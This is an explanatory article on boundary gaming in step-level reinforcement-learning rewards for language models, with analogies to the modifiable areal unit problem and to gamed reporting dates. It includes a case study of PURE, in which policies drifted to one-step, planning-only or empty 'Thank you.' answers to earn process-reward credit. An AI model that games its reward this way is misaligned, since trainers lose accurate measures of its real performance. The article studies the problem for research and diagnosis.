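# Can a Policy Game Its Reward by Shifting Where Credit Boundaries Fall?

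## How a language model's reward is divided among parts of its answer

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it write answers, giving each a score called the reward, and making the kind of writing that scored well more likely. Many current methods divide an answer into units (steps, blocks, segments, single factual claims, or turns of a conversation), score each unit, and combine the scores. Where the divisions fall often depends on what the model wrote. This makes boundary gaming possible, in which reward rises over training because answers are divided in ways that score higher, even though the work in them is no better. Boundary gaming is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

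### Policy, advantage and baseline

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for picking the next token. A sampled answer is a complete sequence of these draws, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. In the simplest setup, the only reward is an outcome reward, given at the end of the answer, which is 1 if the final result matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't.

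Training has to turn that reward into a push on each token. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, give the standard definitions. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the average reward the policy would get if it carried on from there. When the only reward comes at the end, the advantage of a token is the change in value that it brings:

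$$A = V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state after the token. If the policy would finish correctly 40% of the time from a half-written solution, and 70% of the time once it has written one more token, that token has an advantage of 0.3. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the push is. The quantity on the right, $V(s)$, is the baseline. Without a baseline, tokens in answers to easy problems would get large upward pushes merely because the problems were easy.

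Nobody knows the true values, so every algorithm has to estimate them somehow. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does it by comparison. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 of them in that paper), and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group average serves as the baseline. Take four answers, one of them correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's number. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

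### Why one reward for a long answer is a weak signal

Giving a whole answer a single reward is a problem when answers are long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the length of a typical reasoning answer at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents, meaning models that act through tools over many turns, run longer still; in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent's run fails, a bad tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions that follow it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training therefore makes correct steps in failed answers less likely and wrong steps in successful answers more likely. These errors partly average out with enough samples, because good steps appear more often in successful answers,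 but long answers need many samples for that.

GRPO's credit is a little less uniform than it looks because answers in a group often begin with the same tokens, as Sullivan and Koller (2025) point out in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. Suppose the correct answer above shares its opening with two of the wrong ones. The opening then gets +1.73 once and −0.58 twice, a net push of +0.58. It would get exactly the same push if it were a separate unit with a reward of 1/3, the average over the three answers. Sullivan and Koller prove this equivalence in general for the version of GRPO that averages over tokens and makes one update per batch. Once an answer has diverged from all the others, the credit for its remaining tokens reflects only that answer's final reward.

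A process reward model (PRM) gives denser feedback by scoring the intermediate steps. In the best-known early example, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to math problems, then trained a PRM to predict the label at the end of each step. They had already trained the solution-writing model to put each step on its own line, so line breaks marked where steps ended. When the PRM picked one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem, its pick was correct 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than that of a reward model trained only on outcomes.

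*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a setup in which a special marker follows each step and the process reward model (PRM) outputs a score at each marker. The score estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, based only on everything before the marker. The placement of step boundaries therefore also determines where the PRM grades the answer.

It is not settled whether denser feedback improves reinforcement learning. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, PRMs often do better than outcome models at choosing among finished answers, but the advantage is less clear when a policy trains on their scores. Outcome rewards sometimes work better there, and training on PRM scores can lead to severe reward hacking. Dense rewards can also take many more tokens to produce. Monte Carlo estimation,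 for example, avoids a learned grader by stopping at a boundary, having the policy finish the answer several times, and counting the successes. In experiments with a small model, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that these continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. The same token budget allowed 584 updates with the outcome reward and 50 with the dense one.

### Cutting, scoring and combining

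Sullivan and Koller define a process reward model (PRM) as a function that takes an answer and returns a list of pairs, each containing a stretch of the answer and its reward. An outcome reward is the special case with one pair. The definition is useful because it makes dividing the answer part of the reward, which people tend to forget. Anyone who designs such a reward has to decide how to divide the answer, how to score the pieces, and how to combine the scores, and can make each decision separately.

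The boundary rule decides where one unit ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues cut at line breaks. Guo and colleagues compared line breaks, pieces of fixed length, and a rule that counts "cutpoints", positions where the policy gave the token it wrote a probability below a set threshold. With a boundary after every five cutpoints, this last rule reached the best accuracy of the three on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the smallest sampling budget. Placing boundaries every two cutpoints was only slightly better than every five, and every hundred was much worse. So placement matters even when the policy isn't gaming it, but there is no agreed natural unit. Liu and colleagues list defining a step among the open difficulties of training PRMs, because models write in such varied styles. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, observe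 that a step in a mathematical derivation differs from a step in a trace of running code.

The unit scorer gives each unit a number. The scorer may be a learned PRM, a person, a checking program or a Monte Carlo count. It may base the number on the unit alone or on everything up to the unit's end.

The aggregation rule turns the unit scores into a reward. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists three common rules: the minimum, the average, and the score of the last unit. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, so that the result can stand for the probability that every step is correct. DeepSeekMath's process version of GRPO normalises all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the later ones. An early token followed by twenty above-average steps therefore gets twenty positive terms from them, rather than the five it would get from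 five such steps. Length can also matter during the update. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) notes that if the training code averages over all tokens, an action with more tokens contributes more to the update at the same assigned credit.

### Token entropy

Some boundary rules cut where the policy is uncertain, and the usual measure of that is token entropy. If the policy gives the probabilities $p_{t,1},\dots,p_{t,V}$ to the $V$ tokens of its vocabulary at position $t$, the entropy there is

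$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}.$$

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the next token is nearly certain and the entropy is about 0.008 (using natural logarithms). With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is about 0.673. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote on competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. High entropy occurs mostly at words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction, and low entropy mostly at word endings and parts of formulas.

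Entropy is calculated from the whole distribution at a position, so the same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one place and a low-entropy position in another. Entropy also differs from the probability that Guo and colleagues use for their cutpoints. If the software draws the 0.001 token from the first distribution above, that token was very improbable, but the entropy of the position is still 0.008. Both quantities come from the policy's own predictions, which training changes.

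### Six operations and one mistake

Suppose an answer has six operations, such as six lines of arithmetic, and the fourth contains a mistake. The fifth and sixth are correct in themselves, but they use the wrong number produced by that mistake. The answer is divided into units, and a unit scores 1 if everything in it is correct and 0 otherwise. The rows of the table differ only in where the answer is divided.

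| Cuts | Correct units | Mean | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per operation | 5 of 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 0 |
| Two units of three operations | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| One unit for the whole answer | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each correct operation in four units, the wrong one whole | 20 of 21 | 20/21 | 20 | 0 |

For the same piece of work, the mean ranges from 0 to about 0.95 and the sum from 0 to 20, and dividing the work more finely would raise the sum without limit. If the scores are exact, the minimum is always 0, because some unit must contain the mistake and that unit scores 0. But a learned scorer might give 0.1 to the wrong operation alone and 0.4 to a longer unit that contains it, and then the minimum would also depend on how the work is divided.

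Multiplying the unit scores instead favors answers with fewer units. If every unit of a fully correct answer scores 0.98, the product is 0.89 for six units and 0.62 for twenty-four. Lightman and colleagues note this as a slight bias against solutions with more steps. It did little harm in their case, since the product gave 78.2% and the minimum gave 77.6%. They also never trained the solution-writing model on the score, so it could not adapt to the bias.

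A different unit scorer changes the numbers, but the mean score still depends on where the boundaries fall. For example, a scorer could count a unit as correct only if everything up to its end is correct, which is closer to how a process reward model (PRM) that scores prefixes behaves. If an answer has six operations, each its own unit, and the first error is in the fourth, the units score 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 1/2. Splitting each of the first three operations into four units and leaving the other three whole raises the mean to 12/15, or 0.8.

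Now put the four rows of the table into one GRPO group, as four sampled answers with identical operations and different line breaks, and use the mean as the reward. The rewards are 0.83, 0.5, 0 and 0.95, with an average of 0.57. The advantages come out at +0.71, −0.19, −1.55 and +1.03. Training would make the finest cutting more likely and the uncut version much less likely, although no answer in the group is better than any other. Under an outcome reward all four would score 0 and there would be no update. (Training with ScalePRM, a step-level reward method, produced real cases of steps splitting and merging.)

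### Sensitivity, gaming and the fooled grader

A reward is sensitive to its boundaries if moving them changes the reward for the same text. This is a property of the formula, so it can be checked on paper, as in the table. The mean and the sum are sensitive, but some additive rewards are partition-invariant, meaning their unit scores add up to the same total wherever the boundaries fall.

Showing that a policy games boundaries takes more than showing that its reward is sensitive to them. The cuts have to shift during training, the reward has to rise because of the shift, and the results have to be no better by some measure that ignores the cuts, such as the accuracy of final answers. A sensitive reward need not lead to this. If cuts fall at line breaks and the policy never varies them, GRPO has no differences in cutting to compare. If a program cuts every hundred tokens, the policy has much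 less control over the division, though it can still affect what text falls in each piece. Cuts can also shift because the policy has started working in smaller steps, in which case it may make fewer mistakes, and accuracy then rises along with reward. One practical check is to rescore answers from early and late in training under a single fixed boundary rule; if the gain in reward disappears, it came from the cuts.

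Sensitivity and gaming can both occur without the model intending them. In the group of four above, the advantages alone are enough to make the favourable line breaks more probable, even if nothing in the model represents the scoring rule.

Errors in grading a unit's content are a separate problem from shifted boundaries. PRMs learn from imperfect labels, and a policy that trains directly on their output can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. Programs that check final answers also make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. In these cases, some unit gets the wrong score. In the six-operation table, every unit score in all four rows is correct, so a better grader would change nothing. An experimenter can separate the two problems by moving the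 cuts while keeping the text fixed, then changing the text while keeping the cuts fixed.

Padding an answer with extra steps falls somewhere between them. Zheng and colleagues warn that step-level scores let models raise their reward with verbose but vacuous steps. Adding fourteen harmless remarks to the six operations, each on its own line, raises the mean score from 5/6 to 19/20. Whether the remarks fooled the grader depends on what its designers required a step to do. Lightman and colleagues labelled steps neutral if they were correct but made no progress towards the solution, and counted neutral steps as positive in their final scoring. By that standard, the fourteen remarks deserve their scores, and the extra reward comes entirely from their number.

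## Statistical areas and reporting dates: results that depend on the units

Statisticians have known since the 1930s that a result can depend on where the boundaries of the units fall. Census offices publish figures for areas such as counties and districts, which are usually drawn for reasons unrelated to what a researcher later wants to measure. Redrawing the boundaries can change an average or a correlation even when the residents, their incomes and their votes stay the same. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, "modifiable" because the areas could always have been drawn differently. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, credits the name to the geographers Openshaw and Taylor, who used it in 1979.

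### Correlations that grow as areas merge

Gehlke and Biehl published the first evidence in 1934. They compared juvenile delinquency with monthly rents across 252 census areas and got a correlation of −0.502. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line; here, delinquency tended to be lower where rents were higher. They then merged the areas into fewer, larger ones and recalculated the correlation from the same underlying data. Manley (2006), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Phenomenon*, gives their results as −0.606 with 150 areas, −0.685 with 50 and −0.763 with 25. According to Reynolds (1998), in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, the correlation in a second series of theirs started at −0.563, weakened for a while and ended at −0.621.

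The reason lies in what merging throws away. The covariance of two quantities, which is the numerator of their correlation, splits into two parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{between}} + C_{\text{within}}.$$

The covariance between two quantities is the sum of a part from differences between the merged areas and a part from differences inside them. Merging keeps only the first part. It also removes the within-area part of each quantity's variance, which goes into the denominator of the correlation, so the correlation can rise or fall depending on whether the numerator or the denominator shrinks by a larger proportion.

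If six neighbouring blocks of equal size have the values 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 for one quantity and 3, 1, 5, 3, 7, 5 for another, the correlation is 0.45. Merging the blocks in pairs gives averages of 2, 4, 6 for both quantities and raises the correlation to exactly 1. Within every pair, one quantity goes up while the other goes down, but averaging removes this pattern from the data.

The result also depends on how areas are merged. Manley describes a 1964 study by Blalock that started with a correlation of 0.54 between the non-white share of an area's population and the income gap between its white and non-white residents. Blalock then regrouped the areas by several methods. Random grouping gave a correlation of 0.67 with 75 groups, about 0.6 with 30 or 15, and 0.26 with 10. Grouping neighbouring areas gave 0.81 with 10 groups. When Blalock chose the groups to spread out the values of one of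 the two variables, the correlation rose to 0.95. Boundaries that depend on the quantity under study can therefore distort a result much more than boundaries drawn without regard to it.

### Iowa's 99 counties

Openshaw and Taylor's study is the best-known demonstration. They correlated the Republican share of the vote with the share of residents over 65 in Iowa. Across the state's 99 counties the correlation was 0.3466. They then combined the counties into six zones in five different ways, with the results that Manley reproduces:

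| Units | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 99 counties | 0.3466 |
| 6 congressional districts | 0.2651 |
| 6 districts proposed by Republicans | 0.4823 |
| 6 districts proposed by Democrats | 0.6274 |
| 6 functional regions | 0.7128 |
| 6 urban and rural types | 0.8624 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. Age accounts for 7% of the variation in the vote across the congressional districts and 74% across the urban and rural types. A political scientist who saw only one of these maps could reasonably conclude that age hardly mattered or that it mattered more than almost anything else, depending on the map.

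They also tried to find the lowest and highest correlations that regrouping could produce. With 72 zones, which leaves at least 45 counties unchanged, the correlations ranged from −0.579 to 0.927. Manley objects that nobody checked whether the extreme groupings were realistic, since real districts have to meet constraints on shape and population. That objection seems fair for the two extremes but not for the table, where several of the groupings were real districts or serious proposals.

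Random regrouping gives a much narrower range of correlations. Reynolds built artificial data on the map of Iowa's counties, with the same starting correlation and similar clustering of like values, and regrouped the counties at random 1,000 times at each of eight scales. With 45 zones, the correlations for one pair of variables ran from 0.15 to 0.49. Fewer zones normally allow a wider spread, so the extremes that Openshaw and Taylor reported for 72 zones are probably very rare among all possible maps, and finding them would take a deliberate search.

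### Scale and zoning

Geographers distinguish two ways the units can affect a result. The scale effect is the change from using more or fewer units, usually by merging small ones into larger ones. The zoning effect is the change from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of units the same. Gehlke and Biehl's series shows the scale effect, and Iowa's five sets of six zones show the zoning effect.

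A made-up street shows both. It has four blocks, A to D, with 100, 300, 200 and 200 workers. Fifty workers are unemployed in A, and a tenth are unemployed in each of the other blocks. That makes 120 unemployed out of 800, or 15%.

| Units | Unemployment rates | Mean of the rates | Total unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 50%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 20% | 120 |
| A+B, C+D | 20%, 10% | 15% | 120 |
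| A, B+C+D | 50%, 10% | 30% | 120 |
| A+B+C, D | 16.7%, 10% | 13.3% | 120 |

Going from four blocks to two pairs lowers the mean from 20% to 15%, which is a scale effect. The last three rows all have two units, but their means range from 13.3% to 30%, which is a zoning effect. An official could make the street look poor by leaving A on its own, or prosperous by merging A with as many other blocks as possible.

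Manley and Openshaw disagree about whether scale or zoning has the worse effect. Openshaw thought zoning did, because there are many more ways to draw boundaries than to choose a number of zones. Manley puts scale first because an analyst has to settle the number of units before arguing about their boundaries. When a policy writes its own step boundaries, the two effects occur together, since adding a line break changes both the number of steps and what each one contains.

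### Which numbers change

Redrawing the units doesn't change the total. Every unemployed worker on the street belongs to exactly one unit, so the units always add up to 120. The total is fixed because the workers exist before anyone draws a boundary. With the six arithmetic operations, the total could grow because each new unit made another point available.

Averages of rates do change, unless the analyst weights each unit by its size. Washington, D.C. is a real example. Wong gives the non-white share of the city's population as 0.6922. The plain average over 188 census tracts is 0.7241, and over 433 smaller block groups it is 0.7181. Over 27 postal zip codes it is only 0.5613. The size of the discrepancy follows from a short identity. If unit $i$ has population $n_i$ and share $p_i$, then

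$$\frac{\sum_i n_i p_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \bar{p} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n,p)}{\bar{n}},$$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{n}$ are plain averages over the units. The left side is the share for the whole city and is the same for every map. The plain average $\bar{p}$ differs from it whenever large units have systematically higher or lower shares than small ones. In Washington the zip codes with more residents must have had higher non-white shares, so giving every zip code an equal vote pulled the average down.

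This also explains why Washington's result is consistent with simulations by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), which found no substantive effect of the units on means but a strong effect of scale on variances. If a unit's size is unrelated to its value, the covariance is close to zero and the plain average is about right. The plain average becomes inaccurate when size and value are related, as they were when the six operations were cut most finely, with correct work in short units and the mistake in a longer one.

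Correlations and regression results cannot be corrected as simply. In Washington, the correlation between the numbers of white and elderly residents was 0.28 across block groups and 0.32 across tracts. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) reports that regression results were inconsistent across units in both real and randomly generated data.

### What analysts do about it

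One of the earliest proposals was to weight each area by its size. In 1956 Robinson showed that this could produce the same correlation, 0.715, for three different arrangements of one imaginary state. In 1965 Thomas and Anderson pointed out that this result depended on the example and that weighting would work only in special cases. Other researchers have looked for statistics that are less sensitive to scale, but Wong described their success as limited and knew of no general solution.

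A more modest response is to repeat the same calculation on several sets of units and publish the range of results. Wong thinks this is especially practical when a computer system already holds data for several scales and zonings. The range helps readers judge how fragile a result is, but it doesn't show them which answer to use. It also depends on which maps the analyst tried. A few hundred random regroupings of Iowa, for example, would have produced a much narrower range than a determined search could find.

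Using data on individuals avoids the problem, but often such data don't exist or the researcher can't get them. Reynolds and Amrhein, in *Some effects of spatial aggregation on multivariate regression parameters*, call aggregation almost unavoidable in large spatial datasets, partly because of privacy. Some quantities also make sense only for an area. Manley quotes an example from the statisticians Yule and Kendall about wheat and potatoes, which can't grow on the same patch of ground at the same time. Anyone comparing their yields has to choose how large an area to use, and it must be large enough to contain both. Reasoning is a bit like this, because a single token is rarely right or wrong by itself, so someone has to decide how much text to judge at once.

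Manley would rather not remove the effect, because neighbourhoods differ and the way a statistic changes with scale gives information about how people have sorted themselves into places. This is sensible for a researcher studying a city, but less helpful when money depends on the statistic. Manley also describes work by Boyle and Alvanides on Leeds, in northern England, when the European Commission was offering funds to reduce local inequality. Leeds ranked 56th among British cities for deprivation. It rose to 11th when boundaries were redrawn with a smaller population threshold, and to 3rd when it was scored by wards (small electoral areas) instead of whole local authority districts. The difference was enough to decide whether an area got the money.

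### Training agencies that could choose the date

Boyle and Alvanides tried out boundaries as researchers, but under the US Job Training Partnership Act, the training agencies being measured had some control over the boundaries, which were dates. The agencies could earn awards for their measured performance, and they could influence the date on which a trainee's result was recorded. That date can decide which reporting period a trainee counts in. It can also decide the result, because a trainee without a job in May may have one in July.

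A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the choice of reporting date could matter. Suppose an agency gets a bonus if at least 60% of the trainees it records in a year have jobs. It has recorded 100 so far, 64 of them employed, and ten more have finished training without finding work. If it records those ten now, its rate falls to 64 out of 110, or 58%, and it misses the bonus. If it waits until the new year, its rate stays at 64%. An agency with only 50 of its 100 trainees employed will miss the bonus either way, so it should record all ten now and start the next year without them. If the ten are still out of work when the new year starts, the two-year total is the same whichever date the agency picks.

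Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied US training agencies that reported outcomes strategically in 1987–1989 to maximise their awards. The study's most useful finding is that this reporting had a negative effect on the organisation's true goal. It did more than change the dates in the records, and may have taken staff time and other resources away from productive work. The same question of harm applies to boundary gaming. A policy might only move its line breaks, which makes the reward wrong but the answers no worse, or it might start writing worse answers because they can be divided in ways that earn more reward.

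In a later chapter on the programme's incentives, Courty and Marschke (2011) say that earlier studies, including their own from 2004, relied only on the federal guidelines. They call these an incomplete and possibly misleading picture of the real incentive systems, because the states also shaped how the scheme worked. An agency's best date under the federal rules may therefore not always have been its best date in practice. This makes the details of the agencies' strategy less certain, but gives little reason to doubt that they had one.

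Gaming is hard to observe directly because the people doing it have reason to hide it. Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* proposes an indirect test, which compares the correlation between a performance measure and the true goal before and after anyone attaches rewards to the measure. In the paper's model, a fall in this correlation indicates gaming, and data from a public-sector organisation fitted the model's prediction. An experimenter could test a step-level reward the same way, by comparing its correlation with the accuracy of final answers before and after a policy trains on it. The test isn't conclusive, because the correlation can also fall when nearly all the answers become correct and accuracy varies little.

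Koning and Heinrich (2013) report some evidence that performance contracts raise measured performance, but say that distortions often come with them and that some governments have weakened the incentive by returning to fixed payments. Statisticians who worry about areal units have no equivalent remedy, but they mostly don't need one because they aren't paid for finding high correlations.

In Reynolds's simulation, a thousand random groupings of the counties into ten zones gave the same pair of variables an average correlation of 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.26 and a maximum of 0.90. An analyst who picks a map for unrelated reasons will usually get a correlation near the middle of that distribution, but one who is rewarded for a higher correlation and can try many maps will end up near 0.90 without falsifying any data. Reinforcement learning can likewise favor the divisions that earn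 more reward without anyone intending it, as with the four differently divided answers in the GRPO example.

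## PURE: step-by-step grading that ended in one-step answers

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to earn reward for each step of its answer, and it learned to write the whole answer as one very long step. In *Stop Summation*, they describe this as one of three failures they encountered while developing PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), a method that trains a policy on the scores of a process reward model (PRM). The failures have different causes, and only the one-step answers clearly come from a change in the units being scored.

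### The sum and the minimum

Cheng and colleagues built their PRM from the open mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it on PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. A double line break ends a step. According to the model's public description, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, a step's score is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so it lies between −1 and 1. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first error in a solution, the model scored 57.5, above the previous best of 56.5.

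Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. PURE uses the lowest score instead of the sum. The description of PURE's PRM includes a four-step solution to a word problem about plastic flamingos, with scores of 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08. The solution miscounts the pink flamingos in its second step and ends with 30 instead of 24. The scores add up to about 1, roughly what a flawless one-step answer could earn. Their minimum is −0.06, and a step that scores zero or below counts as incorrect.

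In a post about the project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) reject another option, multiplying the scores, because two bad steps with negative scores would produce a positive number and because the product shrinks towards zero in long answers.

To get the minimum without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform each score $r_i$ in an answer of $n$ steps:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

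The fraction is a softmax, a set of weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the lowest score. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on that score. At the paper's setting of 0.1, the third flamingo step gets 75% of the weight and the first almost none, for a total of −0.02. This total is only roughly the minimum, but it gets closer as $T$ falls. The code then adds up the transformed scores as usual. As $T$ approaches zero, the credit for every step up to and including the worst one approaches the minimum, and the credit for later steps approaches zero.

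The transform also removes the simplest reward for padding. Twenty steps that each score 0.5 sum to 10, but their transformed scores sum to 0.5, the same as for a single step with that score.

### How training went

Cheng and colleagues trained three base models on about 8,000 competition problems, sampling eight answers per problem. They rewarded the models with PRM scores alone, verified final answers alone, or PRM scores on every problem plus verified answers on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks under the minimum form of credit.

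| Base model | Untrained | PRM only | Verified only | PRM + a tenth verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

With summed scores, training on the PRM collapsed at policy update 25, even when a tenth of the problems had verified answers. By update 80, the benchmark average had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained model. The minimum form lasted much longer, but with PRM scores alone it also collapsed at about update 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The same thing happened in every run that used only the PRM. The results in the PRM-only column look good because they come from each run's best saved checkpoint.

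The mixed reward averaged 53.3%, but most of its lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.0% with the mixed reward and 45.4% and 45.3% with the other two. The mixed reward also came first on the other two base models, so it probably does help, but by less than its lead in the overall average.

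The paper's title attributes the reward hacking to summation, but the team's published training records, *Logs of PURE*, show that training with summed scores was stable when all 8,000 problems had verified answers. It reached 51.2%, about the same as the 50.9% for the mixed reward with the same number of verified answers. Summation seems to be dangerous mainly when little else in the reward depends on getting the problem right.

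### Three ways to score well without solving the problem

Under summed scores, the policy learned to plan without solving the problem. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, that recommended identities and simplifications but never calculated a number. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the cause with a nine-step answer whose first three steps are planning and whose solution contains mistakes. Before any baseline is applied, the planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the six solution steps get between −0.17 and −1.24. Training on this answer makes the policy more likely to plan and less likely to attempt a solution. With the minimum form, all nine credits are negative, and the first incorrect step gets the largest penalty.

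The number of units matters somewhat here, because summing step rewards increases the total with each additional harmless step. But the policy also changed what it wrote, and it would have avoided the penalties for wrong calculations wherever the line breaks fell.

Another policy, trained with an unsuitable baseline, stopped writing double line breaks. In the published example, it has to find the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It sets up coordinates, finds a midpoint and applies the distance formula over many lines, but never leaves a blank line between them, so the PRM gives the whole answer one score. The result, $\sqrt{545}$, is wrong (the median is 30), though one example isn't enough to tell whether the policy had become less accurate.

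In the remaining failure, which ended the PRM-only runs, the policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. Cheng and colleagues call these zero-step answers. They attribute them to the PRM, which scores each step from the question and the text so far and so cannot detect that nothing will follow a harmless opening. The minimum form makes this worse because an answer with no mathematics has no weak step to lower its score. These replies have fewer units only because the work is missing, so dividing them differently would not make them solutions.

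Verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept the best run stable for 500 steps, but answer checking can also fail. In a run with doubled process rewards, the checker began accepting some long, highly repetitive answers at step 361, and training collapsed four steps later.

### Why each extra step cost something

The one-step answers came from the baseline. PURE compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem, and one version of this comparison uses a step-level baseline. It takes each of the other answers, divides its total transformed score by its number of steps, and averages the results. Call this average $b$. The software subtracts $b$ from the score of every step in the answer it is judging. If the transformed scores of that answer add up to $R$ over $n$ steps, then its first token gets

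$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i^* - b) = R - nb,$$

leaving out the separate term for verified answers and any discounting of later steps. With $R = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, a one-step answer gets 0.7 and a six-step answer gets 0.2. The PRM's overall verdict on the two is the same, but training favors the one with fewer line breaks.

The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite give this result. Its sum runs up to the maximum answer length, which is 8,192 tokens in these experiments. Read literally, the formula would subtract $b$ 8,192 times from the first token of every answer, however many steps the answer had, so it would not favor fewer steps. The paper's explanation, that answers with more steps lose more, requires one subtraction per step. The training records fit that explanation, since the run with this baseline converged to one step per answer.

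The preference also gets stronger as it takes effect. Suppose the other answers all have the same total $R$ and $m$ steps each. Then $b = R/m$, and an answer with $n$ steps gets

$$A = R\left(1 - \frac{n}{m}\right).$$

Writing one step fewer gains $R/m$. For $R = 0.8$, the gain is 0.1 when the others have eight steps and 0.4 when they have two. Nothing in the formula slows the decline in step count before it reaches one.

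If $b$ is negative, each extra step increases the reward instead. With $b = -0.1$ and the same $R$, the one-step answer gets 0.9 and the six-step answer gets 1.4. The PRM's scores can be negative, so $b$ could be negative on problems where the other answers contain steps that the PRM scores as wrong. A policy trained mostly on such problems might have moved towards many tiny steps.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the token about to be chosen. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so pushing on all of them equally has no effect. The proof doesn't apply to $nb$, because choosing a double line break adds another $b$ to what the software will subtract.

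PURE's final version uses a token-level baseline. For each of the other answers, it sums the credit over all token positions and divides by the fixed maximum length, then averages over those answers. The software subtracts this average once from each token's credit, however many steps the answer has. If the baseline is 0.3, the one-step and six-step answers with $R = 0.8$ both start with 0.5. Switching to this baseline removed the preference for fewer steps while the PRM stayed the same, which is good evidence that the earlier baseline caused the preference.

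How an answer is divided into steps could still affect $R$ itself, because the minimum stays the same across divisions only under certain conditions. If a PRM wrongly marks down 5% of correct steps, a correct six-step answer avoids every such error only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step answer. *Stop Summation* gives no evidence that this weaker pressure alone produced one-step answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a collapse to single-step solutions under a different reward, which divides by the number of steps.

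PURE's one-step answers are a slightly imperfect example of boundary gaming, because the policy gained advantage but not reward. In the calculation above, $R$ is 0.8 for both answers. A researcher who watched only the reward, or who rescored early and late answers under a fixed boundary rule, could miss the change, but a chart of the number of steps per answer would show it.

### Answer length in GRPO

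GRPO has a similar weakness with tokens in place of steps. In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers. Each token in answer $i$ therefore gets a push of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The policy controls this denominator. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in one of 1,000. Longer wrong answers are thus discouraged less per token, and shorter correct answers get a stronger push per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by answer length in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't contain it.

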